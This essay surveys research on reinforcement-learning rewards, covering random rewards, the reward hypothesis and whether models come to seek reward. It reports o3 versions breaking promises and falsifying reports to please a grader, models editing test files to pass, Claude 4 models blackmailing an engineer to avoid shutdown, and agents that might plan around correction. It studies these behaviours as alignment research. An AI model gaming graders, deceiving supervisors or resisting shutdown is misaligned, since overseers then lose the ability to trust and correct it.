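Xiong and colleagues report each model's scores at the point in training where its average on the six tests was highest. Choosing that point requires evaluating the model against the right answers. Reporting the best result would also make a model whose score only fluctuated appear to improve, especially on tests as small as the AIME.

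Mao and colleagues calculate that picking one of *N* finished runs adds at most log₂*N* bits of information, so choosing the best of eight adds up to 3 bits. Even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

Their own results show how much the choice can matter. They trained 32 copies of a checkpoint on ordinary word problems with random rewards. The checkpoint scored 20.5% before training, and the mean score afterwards was 14.0%. Fifteen of the copies ended at 5% or below, but the best scored 78.0%. The test had 200 questions, so luck in the test could account for only a few of those points. A developer who kept that copy and deleted the others would have a much better model. The random rewards would have made random changes to the copies, and the developer would have used the answer key to reject the bad ones, which is the process Dennett thought all learning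 requires.

### Existing ability and new ability

Random rewards can bring out ability that a model's usual answers don't show. Mao and colleagues generated their word problems from templates, which makes it less likely, but not impossible, that OLMo had memorized the answers. OLMo's mid-training had also included similar problems. Some of the gain was superficial, but the models were also solving problems. Among the runs trained on unrelated questions, the one with the highest score got 86.5% of the numbers right, though it never used the requested answer format.

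The evidence that random rewards can teach a model something new is much weaker. On Wu and colleagues' fresh arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised Qwen's performance above the best of 16 attempts by the original model, but training with random rewards did not. For OLMo at the end of pretraining, the difference between correct and random rewards was about 75 points. Both models had learned basic arithmetic operations from text, but they needed rewards that identified successful attempts before they could combine those operations reliably.

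Random rewards also don't reliably preserve an earlier improvement. In five runs, Mao and colleagues trained a mid-training checkpoint with correct rewards for 50 updates and then random rewards for 450. Three runs ended between 54.0% and 90.5%. The other two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by update 100 but finished at 1.0% and 3.0%.

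## Whether reward gives a learner its goals

Random rewards can raise a language model's score, but nobody would suggest that a model trained on coin tosses wants the coin to land heads. A reward can change a learner without becoming something the learner pursues. People still often call a system's reward its goal, which can mean three different things:

- A designer can express a goal as a reward, so that collecting the most reward is the same as achieving the goal.
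- Rewards cause changes in a learner, and these may include new goals.
- A learner trained on rewards comes to want reward for its own sake.

Experiments clearly show that rewards change learners. The claims that rewards express goals and that learners want reward are more controversial, and both matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A system that wanted only reward would cheat whenever cheating earned more of it. If a system instead wanted something that merely accompanied reward in training, it might behave well until the two no longer occurred together.

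### Expressing a goal as a reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the learner receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out which goals fit this description.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Since luck affects what happens, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

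- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
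- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their values by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Adding the fifth gives every history a value that the learner can add up step by step:

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

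Here *t* is one step (an observation and an action), *h* is everything after it, *r* is the reward and γ is the discount factor.

Some simple preferences break the fifth condition. Suppose the robot passes two junctions, and its designers want it to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. To favour this, the formula would have to give a right turn at the second junction more reward than a left turn if the robot had first turned left, and less if it had first turned right. It can't do this, because the reward for the second turn doesn't depend on the first.

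The designers can solve this by including the first turn in what the robot observes at the second junction and rewarding the second turn if it differs from the first. More generally, the first four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, since the reward for each step can then equal the change in the history's value. But computing such a reward could require remembering everything that has happened. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) similarly show that if the past never affects which future is better, a reward and a multiplier for each step are enough to express the preferences, while a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

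Memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose the designers want as many points as possible, but no more than one collision on average. Route A earns 5 points with one collision, and route B earns 10 points with two, so they prefer A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out. Planning to take A then gives an average of 2.5 points and half a collision, while planning to take B gives 5 points and one collision. B now satisfies the limit, so the designers prefer it. This change in preference breaks independence, so no reward can reproduce the designers' preferences, however much the robot remembers.

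One could reply that the designers should set a penalty for each collision instead of a limit on the average. Bowling and colleagues don't insist on this. They mention that completeness is also open to doubt, because someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy and yet not consider them equally good. The hypothesis is true of goals that meet the five conditions, but philosophers can still dispute whether every reasonable goal meets them.

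The theorem applies whether the preferences belong to the learner or to its designer. But it covers only what a reward can express. Even if a reward perfectly expresses the designers' goal, we can't conclude from the theorem that a robot trained on it will pursue that goal.

### Reward as a cause and as an aim

According to the philosopher de Font Reaulx, theories of natural agency give reward two conflicting roles. It has to provide update signals, which suggests something simple and innate, and it also has to be what the agent is trying to achieve, though the same thing need not fill both roles.

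Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward mainly causes changes in a learner and does not automatically become its aim. His argument concerns methods such as REINFORCE, in which the reward of 10 determines how much more likely the robot becomes to turn left. The robot doesn't have to observe or represent this number. After training, it might be trying to reach food, go through the green door or collect points. As long as food, the green door and points always occur together, a robot with any of these aims receives the same reward, so training doesn't favor the aim of collecting points.

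Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. So, contrary to a common objection, it need not produce learners that seek high reward. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, many of whom use contraception.

A learner may avoid something that would give it a high reward. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system, but only after they chose to take it, and people choose by what they have already learned to value. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone, and Byrnes compares this to editing one's own reward function.

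Turner's argument has prompted replies. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, a question on an online forum, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers reward the real target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is most plausible for a learner that uses a world model to predict the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction, because its designers built it to seek reward. Training a neural network with a simpler rule might also produce such a planner inside it, much as training models to predict the next word gave them the ability to learn from their prompts.

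Language models raise another difficulty for the argument. The robot starts with no idea of points, so training has no thoughts about points to strengthen. A language model has usually been trained on text about rewards, tests and AI training before it receives its first reward. It can reason about what a grader will check, and if this helps it score well, training will strengthen the habit. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models pursue reward.

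### Testing whether a model follows its grader

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is trying to please its grader, because a good grader rewards what the developers want. Asking the model doesn't help much, since it may recognize the test and give the answer it expects to score well.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and the company's leadership prefers another. A second copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers,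 the model is following the grader.

The documents have to say that the grader and someone else want different things, because models otherwise infer for themselves what each party wants. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

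The method was tested on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but in three of four kinds of task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards pleasing the grader. The original model already had this tendency, and the training to please users was the least successful of the three.

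Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more. The models' preferences between users, leadership and European law changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to every authority they read about.

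They also used documents about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

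The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would be rewarded. In one example, it recalled that the leadership considered a broken promise a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run software tests, and then broke its promise.

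This is the best evidence so far that training by reward can make a model follow its grader, though it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The test measures whether beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, which is not quite the same as wanting reward. A model might follow the grader because it values approval, or because it has some other aim and wants to avoid being retrained.

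The paper collects other evidence for the same conclusion. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of technical data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 gave an even one. Højmark and colleagues picked this example for its clarity. Researchers also found an internal representation of the grader in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using the representation to earn reward.

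### From exploiting rewards to other misbehaviour

A model can learn to exploit a faulty reward without thinking about reward at all. The models that learned to write "python" to satisfy a faulty verifier could have done so through REINFORCE-style updates alone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes such exploitation as a natural consequence of compressing people's many values into a single number or a pass-or-fail check. A model that learns to exploit rewards may also become worse in other ways, which would be more worrying.

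An Anthropic team led by Monte MacDiarmid studied this in November 2025, in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to develop its products. According to Højmark and colleagues, the work showed that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can make it misbehave more widely, including on requests unlike those in training. They suggest that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

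If so, telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed should help. The model still learns the exploit, but it is no longer rewarded for going against its instructions. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduces but does not eliminate the spread of misbehaviour, and later work found that models trained this way can still generalize badly.

The spread can also be subtle enough for a test of misalignment to miss. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to exploit rewards on coding tasks. None gave a misaligned answer on the study's main test. But on three tests of deception, both models were substantially more deceptive than before, except that o3-mini did not invent facts more often. An internal feature linked to toxic characters was also more active in GPT-4o, even while its answers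 on the main test looked harmless.

Højmark and colleagues could examine whether exploitation is linked to following the grader, because the research group Redwood Research gave them two models that it had trained on coding tasks with poor supervision. Both had learned to pass software tests by editing the test files. In one of the style tests, the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The model based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

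The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than a trick for passing tests. How much more general seems to vary a lot between models. Redwood had independently noticed that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster and talked about it more openly.

### The debate over the era of experience

Sutton believes a learner needs a goal, so he favours much more reinforcement learning in AI systems. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, and that developers have nearly exhausted the best human data. They say future agents should instead learn from long streams of their own experience. As an early example, they cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people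 and then generated a hundred million more.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they come from results. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it may reject a good idea that nobody has tried, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty. They list heart rate, exam results, profit and carbon dioxide levels among the possible sources of grounded rewards.

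A single measurement would be a poor goal for a general assistant, so one proposal uses a neural network to choose and combine measurements according to the user's request. For the request "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination in response. In effect, the system would optimize user satisfaction at the upper level and physical measurements at the lower level.

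Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but he objects that nobody knows a reward that would give it good aims. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result in five years' time could bribe the examiner, or steal money to pay for better teaching. Adding user satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or threaten the user into reporting it.

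Choosing among measurements wouldn't solve the problem if every available combination rewarded something dangerous. Byrnes compares the possible rewards to a hundred-dimensional "snake pit", where a sophisticated way of moving around doesn't help.

In a podcast, Silver described how such a system might avoid the outcome of a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He said the system would notice as soon as too many paperclips started to distress people, and would change what it was optimizing. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replied that an agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress could also earn that reward by suppressing the signs.

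Developers currently deal with bad rewards by watching an agent, switching it off and correcting the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and then fail, because a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Rewarding only short-term results would limit such plans, but developers would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

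These examples show what an agent would do if it pursued its reward perfectly, but by Turner's argument it may not. Byrnes accepts that an agent's learned values can differ from its reward, but he regards this as a second source of error, in addition to a bad reward, and sees no reason why the two should cancel. That seems right, but the second error makes it harder to infer any particular bad behaviour from a bad reward.

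The debate also depends on how much future systems will learn from human data. Byrnes thinks that today's language models are mostly as kind as they appear, because they acquire their habits from human writing, and nearly all people have some innate concern for others. An agent that learned mainly from rewards would lack this source of kindness. He is nearly certain that it would be callous and act kindly only when it benefited from doing so. This is a strong claim about systems that no one has built, but the o3 results give it some support, since a model first trained on human writing became more attentive to its grader as reward training continued.

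In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that developers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language, so failures to specify a goal will become serious again. A language model used as the judge can interpret a word like "fitness", but language models have made mistakes as verifiers, and an agent trained against one could learn to exploit those mistakes. Byrnes believes that a good reward function probably exists and is trying to find one, partly by studying how the human brain makes compassion rewarding.

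### Teaching values with reasons and stories

If good rewards are so hard to write, developers might teach values in some other way. Anthropic had a reason to try this after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that reward training did not create this behaviour. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so a model acting by itself relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

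The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate answers in which the AI refused the unethical option. This helped surprisingly little. They then used answers in which the AI also discussed the values behind its refusal. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model took the unethical option in tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

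| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice is the most interesting case because advice looks unlike the tests. A model that has practised refusing blackmail may have learned only to recognize blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on giving advice did best on a broader automated assessment, despite using a small fraction of the data.

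Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. The stories described the characters' thoughts and feelings as well as their actions. Many were about difficult everyday conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on both the documents and the stories reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later training by reward, and that training improved the model's behaviour further.

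Part of this training may teach the model about Claude without making it identify with Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed.

The models in the imitation experiments learned from text without being rewarded for their own choices, but the text itself depended on evaluation. An earlier Claude model drafted each piece of advice, compared it with the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the rate of unethical choices rose to 19%.

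Kutasov and colleagues don't offer their methods as a replacement for good rewards. They don't believe that reasons and stories would prevent a model from learning to exploit rewards in training environments that encourage it. This is a serious limitation, because developers keep adding such environments as they train models for longer and more varied tasks.

### Predictors that are not rewarded for acting

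Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would avoid the problem by building an AI that doesn't pursue goals in the world. He calls it Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The system would form explanations of what it observes and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. No one would reward it for pleasing users or bringing about results. It also wouldn't simply imitate text, since text comes from people who have aims. If someone had written that a bridge is safe, the system would treat this as something a person said and estimate separately whether it is.

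Researchers could ask such a system about diseases or materials. It could also supervise a less trustworthy agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

The main objection is that the system may have goals again as soon as someone uses the predictor to choose actions. If a program repeatedly uses the predictor to find which of a robot's possible movements is most likely to lead to food, and then makes that movement, the robot as a whole pursues food even though the predictor has no preference for it. The robot arm that planned towards a photograph worked in much this way. With a good enough predictor, the combined system could find the same harmful shortcuts that Byrnes fears from an agent trained on rewards.

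Bengio's supporters can answer that the goal would then be in the question, where people can read it and change it without retraining the predictor. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in billions of weights, but some questions would still be unsafe. For example, "Which plan will most improve my fitness?" describes what the user wants as incompletely as a reward for steps does.

Predictions can also affect what they predict. If many people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A developer who trained the predictor on whether its published forecasts came true would be rewarding it for influencing events as well as for understanding them. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep the training separate from the effects of the forecasts, which becomes harder as more people rely on the forecasts.
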